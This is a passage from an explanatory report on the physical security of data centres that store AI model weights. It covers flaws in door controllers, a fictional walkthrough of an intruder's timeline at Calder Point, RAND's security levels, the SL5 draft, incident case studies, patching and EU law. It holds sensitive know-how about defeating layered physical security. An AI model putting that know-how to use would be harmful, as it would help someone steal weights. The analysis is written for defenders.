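| Layer | How Calder Point runs it | After the door system is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at the gate | Checks names against a visitor list on the door server | Admits the accomplice, whose name is now on the list |
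| Lobby door | Door controller | Opens |
| Mantrap (a small room with two doors) | Door controller keeps one door locked while the other is open | Both doors open |
| Two-person rule | Door controller requires two badges | No longer applies |
| Server hall door | Door controller | Opens |
| Motion alarm in the hall | Separate alarm system | Alerts the guards |
| Cameras | Separate network, with recordings stored off-site | Record the accomplice |
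| Cage around the servers | Padlock, with the key in a safe | Holds until someone cuts it |
| Encryption of stored weights | Keys in another building | Still protects a stolen drive |

Five of the nine layers fail together because they depend on the same server, so Calder Point has five independent protections, counting the door system as one. RAND asks for two independent security layers at its third level, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth. Those numbers apply to the protection of weights as a whole, but a site that counted its doors separately could easily overestimate how many independent layers it has.

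The least obvious failure is at the gate, where a guard who trusts a compromised visitor list will admit anyone the intruder adds to it. Calling the employee supposedly expecting the visitor would restore this layer of security, provided the guard doesn't get the phone number from the same server.

The value of the other layers depends on whether guards arrive before the accomplice finishes. Suppose the accomplice sets off the motion alarm on entering the hall, then takes four minutes to find the right cage, three to cut the padlock and two to open a rack and attach a device, for a total of nine minutes. Thiergart and colleagues adopt response times from the American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, which allow five minutes where sensitive material is in the open and 15 where it is in approved containers. Guards arriving after five minutes would find the accomplice still cutting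 the padlock, but after 15 they would find the padlock cut and the accomplice gone.

Now remove the remaining layers one at a time, keeping the five-minute response:

- **No motion alarm:** Everything depends on a guard noticing one figure on a screen at 2 a.m. If nobody does, the accomplice has as long as the job takes.
- **No cameras:** The guards still respond, but if the accomplice has already left, they may not know which equipment to inspect.
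- **No padlock:** The accomplice needs six minutes, so the guards have only one minute to spare. A cage with an electronic lock on the same door server would be just as weak.
- **No encryption:** Any drive that leaves the building takes readable data with it, even if the guards discover the theft minutes later.

Calder Point would also have fared worse if it had bought its doors and cameras as one system. The 2026 flaw in Johnson Controls' C-CURE affected the company's victor video software as well, so a single attack might have defeated both the doors and the cameras.

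The Security Industry Association (2025), an American trade body, reports that some data-center operators discovered after the warranty had run out that security components were missing or wrongly installed, and that some data centers opened before their perimeter system was working. The association's members sell security equipment and services, so they have an interest in describing such failures, but the examples are specific enough to take seriously, such as cameras that were supposed to recognize faces but were mounted 18 feet up.

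### What security levels and standards require at the door

RAND's report sets out five security levels. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 should stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Its physical measures become stricter at each level:

| Level | Physical measures for the weights |
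|---|---|
| SL1 | Storage mainly in ordinary cloud data centers, which have guards |
| SL2 | Entry only for authorized people; restrictions on visitors and a record of their visits |
| SL3 | Guards or locks at all times; frequent searches for intruders and routine searches for unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | More guards; a meticulous record of all access; no personal devices near the equipment |
| SL5 | Supervision of everyone who enters; rigorous device inspections |

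Searches and supervision would still work if the door system failed, but the access record might be incomplete, since a compromised controller can omit an entry. RAND also recommends, from SL3 upward, tests in which professionals try to get into the building, and good testers would presumably try the door network.

A company that stores its weights with a standard cloud provider automatically meets RAND's SL2 requirement for guarded data centers. That is reasonable for a low level, since the large providers have more experience guarding buildings than most of their customers. But it means an AI developer can meet the requirement without knowing what controls the doors.

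RAND names hacked door systems as a threat, but its lists of measures don't mention door controllers. The SL3 supply-chain measures might cover these controllers, since RAND says those measures extend even to air conditioners.

#### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach the highest security level, SL5, by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues published the task force's first draft standard in March 2026. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion, and years to carry out the attack.

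The draft requires a mantrap at every entrance to a protected zone, with interlocking doors, sensors that detect a second person slipping through, and more than one proof of identity. It also requires at least two fully vetted people to be present at all times, one of whom must escort anyone with a lower clearance.

The draft is less strict about the computers that operate those entrances. It is based on the U.S. government's general catalog of security controls, which includes a requirement that devices prove their identity before connecting. The draft applies this requirement to the AI chips in the most protected part of the network, and also requires those chips to reject firmware that their maker has not signed. Dormakaba's door controllers have failed at the first task, and Johnson Controls' iSTAR Ultra has failed at the second. The draft does not extend either requirement to door controllers,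 even though a mantrap may depend on a controller to keep its two doors from opening at the same time.

This may be a gap in a first draft rather than a deliberate choice. The document covers only measures that take years to prepare, and for the building it relies on the intelligence community's standards, which include detailed specifications for access control. Its open questions include whether protected zones can share power, cooling and fire suppression, and should also include whether they can share a door system.

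#### Standards for data centers and door systems

NIST's *Electronic Physical Access Control Systems* (2021) describes an overlay, a set of additions to a general catalog, that a government working group wrote for door systems. It isn't about AI, but the SL5 draft is an overlay on the same catalog, so combining the two should be fairly easy.

Other documents cover data centers more generally. The ISO/IEC international standard *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures* (2024) sorts a data center's spaces into protection classes and has a section on levels of access control. One of the Security Industry Association's 12 principles (2026) calls for overlapping layers so that no single control is a single point of failure. Calder Point shows how a site could violate that principle while appearing to follow it.

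The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared existing data-center standards with AI's needs. It concluded that operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, matters more when the attacker is a capable state. Until an AI-specific standard exists, the foundation recommends starting from the government's baseline for high-impact systems.

Work on such standards continues. For a July 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed special facilities for running trained models at SL5, and argued that builders could begin with existing technology. Operators would have to accept restricted physical access, limited connections and software that can't easily be changed.

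AI companies' safety policies set the protection a model needs according to its dangers. RAND found in 2024 that these policies often named the attackers a company should be able to resist but did not yet contain concrete security plans. Companies have since revised their policies. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but the draft states that being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsement, so it doesn't commit either company to any door security measures.

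Data-center operators are already spending more on physical security. In a survey reported by AFCOM, an association for data-center professionals, 84% of respondents had changed their physical security requirements in the previous 12 to 24 months. Common changes included more surveillance, stricter vetting of contractors, and stronger perimeters and access controls. Adding more doors to the same vulnerable server would provide less protection than expected, because an attacker who compromised the server could open all of them.

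### Meta's 2021 outage

On October 4, 2021, Facebook (now Meta) went offline for much of the day. According to the company's account (Facebook, 2021), engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command that accidentally disconnected all its data centers from one another. A tool that should have blocked the command failed to because of a bug.

The engineers could not repair the network remotely because their normal and backup connections had both failed. Facebook sent staff to the data centers, but they needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures. The company explained that the buildings are hard to get into and that the equipment is hard to modify even with physical access.

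Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) says that employees were locked out of their offices because their digital badges had stopped working. Bisnow, a property news site, reports that the outage affected the keycard system, and Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, cites news reports that engineers could not get into the data centers. Facebook's account mentions neither badges nor door controllers, so the evidence for a badge failure at the offices is secondhand. It is uncertain whether the same failure delayed anyone at a data center.

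It is also unclear why badges would have failed, since modern controllers can work without a server. The engineers who could fix the systems may not have been on the controllers' stored access lists. An insider quoted by Bisnow said that the people with physical access did not know how to fix the systems. A controller cut off from its server would still have admitted the regular staff but could not have received new permissions for the specialists. This explanation would fit both the press reports and Facebook's account, but nobody has confirmed it.

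The outage is good evidence that one failure can disable a network and slow its repair. The reports describe doors that stayed shut, so the outage isn't evidence that a network failure lets intruders in.

An attacker could still exploit such a situation. RAND warns that intruders may disrupt an important service, expecting staff to bypass their usual defenses in the rush to restore it. If the badge system were down and a dozen engineers were waiting at the door, a guard would be under great pressure to let them all in. Facebook's delay suggests that its staff followed the procedures, and the company said that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery.

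### The data-center logins stolen by 2023

Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Scored Corporate Giants' Logins for Data Centers* (February 2023) reported that hackers had obtained emails and passwords for the customer-support websites of two large Asian data-center operators, GDS of Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (STT GDC) of Singapore. This affected about 2,000 of their customers. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics listed Alibaba, Amazon, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent among them. All five develop AI models, but the published accounts don't say that any AI systems were in the buildings concerned.

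The information came from a security company that had been following the hackers since 2021. Resecurity's *Cyber Attacks on Data Center Organizations* describes several things that bear on physical access:

- **Visitors:** The hackers took over an internal email account that one operator used to register visitors.
- **Cameras:** They obtained a list of the cameras monitoring the data center, with relatively simple passwords. Data Center Dynamics puts the number of cameras at about 30,000.
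- **Identity checks:** They collected over 2,000 records that probably included references to ID cards, which Resecurity thinks the operator used to verify customers.
- **Customer websites:** They appear to have tried to log in to the websites of ten more organizations. These sites had features for access permissions and for moving equipment in and out.

Of the stolen access, the visitor account came closest to giving the hackers control of a door. Someone who controls it might be able to register a false visitor, which would give the guards a seemingly valid reason to admit a stranger. The result would be much the same as adding a badge to an access list, but it would not require a flaw in a door controller. Resecurity does not report that the hackers registered anyone or that anyone entered a facility. It specifically warns that visitor records could reveal which of a customer's employees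 were responsible for the data center.

The hackers also looked into "remote hands", a common service in which a data center's technicians work on customers' machines on request. By sending a false request, an attacker might get a technician with a valid badge to unplug a server or connect a device, without needing a hacked door or an accomplice.

Both operators disputed the danger. GDS said the website handled only non-critical matters, such as support tickets and equipment deliveries, and that requests typically needed offline confirmation. If staff did confirm each request offline, that check would have stopped most false visitors and deliveries. STT GDC said its ticketing tool had no connection to critical systems and that it had seen no unauthorized access. According to Data Center Dynamics, the hackers logged in to at least five customer accounts, including that of China's main foreign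 exchange trading platform.

Resecurity sells protection against such thefts, and the operators had reputations to defend, so neither side is neutral. They agree only that hackers had some customers' logins and that nobody has reported a physical intrusion. The camera list is probably the more worrying detail for a compute facility, because an intruder who can watch the cameras may be better able to avoid the guards.

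### How serious a route is this?

A compromised door system is worth taking seriously because a state that can spend $1 billion on stealing a model can also afford to send someone to the door. The state may not need its own agents, since capable attackers can, according to RAND, anonymously hire local criminals at almost no risk to themselves. The lack of known cases is weak evidence against such an attacker, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they knew of had never become public.

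Better network security would also make the building a more attractive target. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers still sometimes keep model weights on researchers' laptops but will probably move to keeping them only in data centers. The SL5 draft would cut the protected network off from the internet and physically limit how fast data can leave the area holding the weights. A thief who can't copy terabytes over the network has more reason to break into the building, and the door controllers may have received less security attention than the AI chips.

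The counterargument is that an attacker usually has better options. A remote intruder can try again after a failure, from a country that won't arrest them, whereas an accomplice in a server hall may get only one chance. A developer that offers its model over the internet has to keep the weights on machines that serve outside users, so attackers often have a network route to them. Only seven of RAND's 38 methods involve unauthorized physical access, and only one of those involves evading electronic door systems. Counting methods doesn't measure how often attackers use them, but physical breaches are also a minority in public records. Of more than 20,000 data breaches reported in the United States, almost 12% had some physical element, which need not have involved a door.

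Insiders are an even stronger reason for doubt. An employee who works with the weights already has a badge and a login. RAND's experts disagreed widely about physical attacks but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Some secrets can also be stolen without entering a server hall, because an engineer can simply remember the ideas behind a model. A later RAND report lists 44 ways to steal these ideas, known as algorithmic insights.

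For the theft of weights from a typical facility today, the second argument is stronger. Someone who can break into a well-run company's door network is already inside its systems, and will often find it easier to reach the weights over the network than to recruit a burglar. Physical entry becomes more useful if the site has cut its most important machines off from other networks. It is also more useful for sabotage, because an intruder with a few minutes in the data hall can damage equipment without decrypting anything.

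An outside hacker who exploits a flaw in the door system can also help an insider. Most people who work at a data center, such as cleaners and delivery staff, can't enter the rooms with the most sensitive machines, but the hacker could let one of them in by altering the access list, as with the cleaner's badge at Norfield Labs. A company that concentrates its vetting on the few people with access to the weights is relying on the door system to keep everyone else out.

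## Patching, network separation and who is responsible

A door system's security depends on several organizations. For a Mercury board, HID writes the firmware, an OEM partner sells the board under its own name, an installer fits it, and the building owner pays for its upkeep. A fix usually has to pass through all of them before it protects a door.

### From the researcher to the door

The first delay can come before the manufacturer reads the report. Stockenreitner and Schober found the first dormakaba flaws on March 18, 2024, and wrote to the company's security address on April 2 and April 5 but got no reply. Staff at two general addresses answered that they did not handle Austrian customers, although the flaws had nothing to do with Austria. The researchers could not send the details through a secure channel until April 12, after dormakaba's security chief had contacted them.

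Once the maker writes a fix, its partners have to pass it on. CISA published its warning about the Mercury flaws on June 2, 2022, and Genetec published its notice two weeks later. Customers without a login for Genetec's download portal had to write to a sales address. Partners have good reason to take some time, because firmware that doesn't work with their server software could stop badges from working at every customer's site.

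The installer and the owner can add much longer delays. Suppose that Norfield Labs, the fictional company with 15 controllers and 60 doors, uses boards like these. The maker releases a fix on March 1, and the partner tests it and posts it on March 22. The installer visits Norfield twice a year and next comes on May 20. Updating a controller restarts it, and one laboratory refuses to have its doors out of service that day, so the technician updates 13 controllers and leaves two for the November visit. The eight doors on those two controllers stay vulnerable for more than eight months after the maker released the fix.

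Installing the update may not be enough. Some of the exos fixes also need manual work, such as changing the database password, according to heise. Later maintenance can also make a controller vulnerable again. On older K7 firmware, a controller that a technician had reset to factory settings could keep its default root password until it received the correct time.

Owners also need to know exactly what they have. dormakaba's *Security Advisories* has separate entries for the server, the controllers and one model of registration unit. A registration unit is the device at the door that reads badges or PINs, and units of this model are vulnerable if they have firmware older than version 0039 or an earlier serial number. An owner without an inventory would have to inspect the devices one by one.

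### Three disclosures compared

| | HID VertX | HID Mercury | dormakaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report to the maker | February 25, 2016 | Not given in Trellix's announcement | April 2, 2024 |
| Publication | March 28, 2016 | June 2022 | January 26, 2026 |
| Time between them | 32 days | Unknown | 664 days |
| Fixes at publication | Ready | Ready for seven of eight flaws | Ready for most flaws, with gaps on the older hardware |

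Dormakaba was faster than the 664 days suggest. The company confirmed the first flaws on May 7, 2024, and by September a technician could say which ones the next release would fix. In November the researchers reported more flaws, this time in the newer K7 hardware, which added to the work already under way. But Stockenreitner and Schober also list six messages in 2024 that got no response, which technical difficulty doesn't explain.

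A long delay before disclosure gives the maker time to prepare fixes without alerting attackers, but it also leaves owners unaware that they should protect themselves. Some dormakaba customers could have moved their controllers to a separate network in 2024 if they had known that any computer could send an unlock command. The company told heise that it knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaws. This is some evidence that the delay did little harm, though such break-ins can be hard to detect.

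Johnson Controls released its iSTAR fixes at least seven months before CISA published the flaws. Owners who install every update were therefore protected before attackers learned of the flaws, but those who wait for a warning, perhaps because each update means paying for a technician, had no protection until the warning came. The same happened when HID fixed four Mercury flaws without a public record. A maker could reduce the problem by labeling a release as an urgent security update and withholding the details.

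### What each defense stops

No single defense covers all the flaws. The table compares five defenses against six attacks, assuming the owner applies each one correctly and on its own.

| Attack | Updating | Controller's website off | Segmentation | Separate certificates | Comparing records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VertX blink command | Stops it | No effect | Blocks office computers | No effect | May reveal it |
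| Mercury website flaws | Stops them | Stops them | Blocks office computers | No effect | May reveal them |
| Unlock command to a dormakaba K7 | Works only with certificates on | No effect | Blocks office computers | Stop it, except from another controller | May reveal it |
| Unlock command to a dormakaba K5 | No fix | No effect | Blocks office computers | K5 lacks mutual TLS | May reveal it |
| Keyboard plugged into an iSTAR controller | No fix | No effect | No effect | No effect | May reveal it |
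| Badge added from a server the intruder already controls | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Can reveal it |

#### Updating and replacing

Updating the firmware is the only defense in the table that removes a programming error from the controller. It works only against flaws the maker knows about, so the Mercury board in the filmed demonstration was vulnerable even with the newest firmware. Badges may not work while a controller restarts for an update, and someone should test each lock and alarm afterwards.

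When the old hardware can't run the fix, as with the K5 and mutual TLS, the remaining option is to replace it. The owner has to pay for the new boards and for rewiring and testing every door. New hardware may not be secure either. The K7 had critical flaws, and a replacement K7 left on its original firmware could have several of them.

#### Turning off unused features

Turning off a Mercury controller's website protects the controller with almost no drawback, but it would not have protected a VertX controller, because the VertX flaw was in the discovery service. Owners therefore need to know which service contains a flaw before relying on this method, or else turn off every service they don't need.

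Dragos, the company whose researcher found the 2025 iSTAR flaws, recommends switching iSTAR Ultra controllers from "Pro Mode" to "Ultra Mode", whatever firmware they run.

#### Segmentation

Segmentation puts the door equipment on its own part of the network, behind a firewall that allows only the connections the system needs. It is the most widely useful defense in the table because it works against undiscovered flaws and can protect hardware that will never get a fix.

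A firewall between the offices and the doors still leaves the door controllers able to reach one another. Norfield's server and 15 controllers make 120 possible pairs, and on a shared network all of them can communicate. The system normally needs only 15 of those pairs, the server with each controller. (Some products also need controllers to exchange data directly, for instance to enforce an anti-passback rule.) If the firewall also blocks traffic between the other 105 pairs, an intruder who takes over the controller at the visitors' entrance can't use it to attack the one at the server room.

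All 15 remaining connections lead to the management server. An intruder who controls that server can send false settings to every door, and the firewall will let them through as ordinary traffic. The server is also hard to isolate, since administrators need to reach it from their desks. Segmentation therefore concentrates the risk in one machine, which is an improvement only if the owner protects that machine much better than an ordinary office computer.

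Remote maintenance gives intruders another possible way into the network. CISA recommends a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into the site, but warns that a VPN is only as secure as the devices connected to it. If an installer's laptop is infected, an intruder could use its VPN connection to get past the firewall.

CISA and its partners now describe defenses that rely on a network's outer boundary as inadequate for equipment that controls physical processes. They advise owners to move toward "zero trust", in which a device must prove its identity wherever it is on the network, according to *CISA, Partners Release Joint Guidance on Adapting Zero Trust for OT*, a summary of their guidance. They still include segmentation as one layer among several, and acknowledge that old equipment makes the change difficult.

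#### Separate certificates

Mutual TLS, with a certificate authority used only for door equipment, implements part of the zero-trust idea. Like segmentation, it doesn't help once an intruder controls the real server.

The main drawback of mutual TLS is that certificates expire and must be renewed. A controller with an expired certificate may lose contact with the server and be left with an outdated access list. An owner who turns on mutual TLS needs a reliable way to renew certificates and an alert when a controller goes offline.

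#### Comparing records

Checking the access list and door log against outside records is the only measure in the table that helps after an intruder has taken over the server, although it doesn't prevent the intrusion. It also catches ordinary mistakes, such as a former employee's badge that nobody canceled.

Checking access lists is tedious, so it makes sense to start with the shortest and most sensitive ones. At Norfield, an auditor could spend a few minutes each week checking the 14 people allowed into the server room, and check the other 886 badge holders twice a year.

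Backups of the list need to go back to before a false badge was added, which could be months before anyone notices it. Trellix cites a 2021 IBM study in which organizations took an average of 223 days to identify a breach that began with a physical security compromise, though that figure isn't specific to hacked doors. If Norfield kept backups for only 30 days and noticed a false badge 223 days after it was added, every backup would contain the badge.

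### What an approval proves

Owners can rarely test a controller themselves, so many look for certification. The Mercury board had several certifications and was on the Approved Products List of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the American government. Trellix accepted the certifications as legitimate but wrote that such labels don't necessarily mean rigorous testing, and that buyers should evaluate products independently.

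The opposing argument starts with the purpose of the list, whose full name refers to FIPS 201, the standard for federal employees' identity cards. *Security Convergence* (2022), guidance from the Interagency Security Committee, which sets security standards for civilian federal buildings, presents buying from the list as one way to authenticate people. This means establishing that the person at the door holds a genuine card and, at stricter sites, knows the PIN or has the right fingerprint.

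The committee treats securing the computers as a separate task. An agency has to choose protections from NIST's catalog, write them into a security plan and get a senior official's authorization before putting the system into operation. A product can therefore qualify for the list by verifying federal cards correctly and still let a stranger on the network switch the relay.

This is a fair defense of the list, but it doesn't justify how people use it. A buyer who reads that a controller is "approved for government use" could easily assume the approval covers protection against hacking, and sellers have little reason to correct them. The committee also doesn't run the list, and GSA does not appear to have answered Trellix publicly.

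Approval of one firmware version is also weak evidence that the next is secure. A Mercury update added the firmware upload page that the researchers used in their final attack. Independent tests might have caught the problem, but Schober told heise that outside testers almost never get realistic access to complete systems of this kind. A buyer can at least ask which firmware version the certifier examined and whether anyone tried to attack it over a network.

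### What the law requires

Until recently, makers of door controllers could often choose whether to tell anyone about attacks on their products. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) changes this for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report attacks since September 11, 2026, and the main security requirements apply from December 11, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) confirms that the reporting rules took effect on schedule.

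Amendments are still possible. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital rules. Negotiations in the European Parliament have paused because of a dispute within its largest party group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The package has not delayed the reporting rules.

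#### Reporting attacks

Under the reporting rules described on the European Commission's web page *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. The reporting rules set no deadline for the fix itself.

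Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer sends the notification to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Brombach (2026), in *CRA Reporting*, mistakenly describes the notification as a public report. The act separately requires the manufacturer to inform affected users.

The duty applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw on a system without its owner's permission. Researchers testing their own equipment don't count. If the duty had existed earlier, it would probably not have applied to VertX, Mercury or dormakaba when their flaws became public, because nobody knew of any attacks. If the eMerge E3 was sold in the EU, the duty would have applied to it as soon as its maker learned of the attacks that began in 2020, years before owners could be sure of a fix.

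As Brombach notes, the reporting duty includes products already on the market, so it covers old controllers. But a manufacturer can report only what it knows, and a controller may hold no trace of an intruder having used it to open a door.

#### Requirements for new products

From December 2027, manufacturers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Products must also be secure by default, allow security updates and protect against unauthorized access, according to the text reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu. An interface like dormakaba's, which by default unlocked a door for any computer that sent a request, would very likely break the rules on defaults and unauthorized access. Manufacturers will also have to publish information about flaws they have fixed, which should end most undisclosed fixes.

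The Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a manufacturer, also on cyberresilienceact.eu, includes anyone who has a product made and markets it under their own name. An OEM partner that puts its brand on a Mercury board therefore has a manufacturer's duties and can't simply refer customers to HID.

Door systems face somewhat stricter rules than most products. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025) includes systems that control people's access to physical locations. Makers of these systems may assess their own products if they fully apply the EU's harmonized standards, according to Bauer Group's *Product Lists (Annex III & IV)*, a company's guide to the act. Otherwise, they need an outside examination. A European conformity mark on a controller may therefore rest on the maker's own assessment, so buyers should ask about the mark as they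 would about the GSA list.

The biggest limit of these rules is that controllers sold before December 11, 2027, are exempt from the main requirements unless someone substantially modifies them later. Owners keep door controllers for many years, so much of the equipment in European buildings will remain exempt well into the 2030s.

#### Duties on owners

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates companies that make and sell products, and an owner who never installs an update doesn't violate it. Other laws cover some owners. The Interagency Security Committee cites FISMA, an American law that requires every federal agency to run a security program for its information systems, including those that contractors provide. In the EU, the NIS2 directive requires most larger data-center operators to manage risks to their networks and the networks' physical surroundings, and to report significant incidents.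 For many other buildings, the contract with the installer matters more than any statute. If the contract doesn't mention security updates, the installer may have no obligation to provide them.

### Facilities staff or IT staff

Somebody in the owner's organization has to read the manufacturer's notices, book the technician and check the access list. Facilities or security staff usually know the doors, the guards and the fire rules, while IT staff know how to update a server, configure a firewall and renew a certificate. Maintaining a door controller requires both kinds of knowledge, and nobody watches for updates if each department assumes the other is doing it.

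*Mercury Security flags cybersecurity gap in access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey of 561 security professionals in which 74% said that coordinating cybersecurity and IT had become more complex. The share who said their controllers lacked cybersecurity features rose from 21% to 32% in a year. Mercury commissioned the research and sells new controllers, so it benefits from such answers. The rise may also mean that people have learned what to look for, since controllers don't lose features as they age.

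The Interagency Security Committee, which CISA chairs, argues that buildings are less secure when the two groups work separately, but it doesn't insist on merging them. One of its models is a single office for all security, and its example is a manager whom NASA appointed in 2008 to coordinate security across the agency. Another is a written agreement that names the security department as the system's owner and the IT department as its service provider. A second agreement then specifies, among other things, how reliable the system has to be.

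U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) chose the second model in 2020. Its IT office manages the door system's hardware, software and firmware, while its security office tracks and audits who may enter. This division assigns updates to people who already do that work, and IT staff, who could alter the access list from the server, know that someone else reviews it.

The evidence for this arrangement is thin. The committee presents USCIS as a good example but gives no figures on how quickly the agency installs updates or whether it has fewer break-ins. The change also put the door system on the agency's network, which makes a firewall around the door equipment more important. Shared administrator accounts would be another weakness, because anyone who stole one IT password could then get into both the file servers and the building.

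Even so, the USCIS model is probably the best starting point for most sites, because IT departments normally handle patching but not decisions about who may enter. The model works only if the agreement assigns specific jobs. At Norfield, for example, IT could install an update, a guard could test all 60 doors, and the security office could compare the access lists from before and after the update.

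A company that rents space in someone else's data center can't assign responsibility for patching and network separation internally, because the landlord runs the doors. It would have to write those duties into the lease, along with a right to see the access list for its own rooms.
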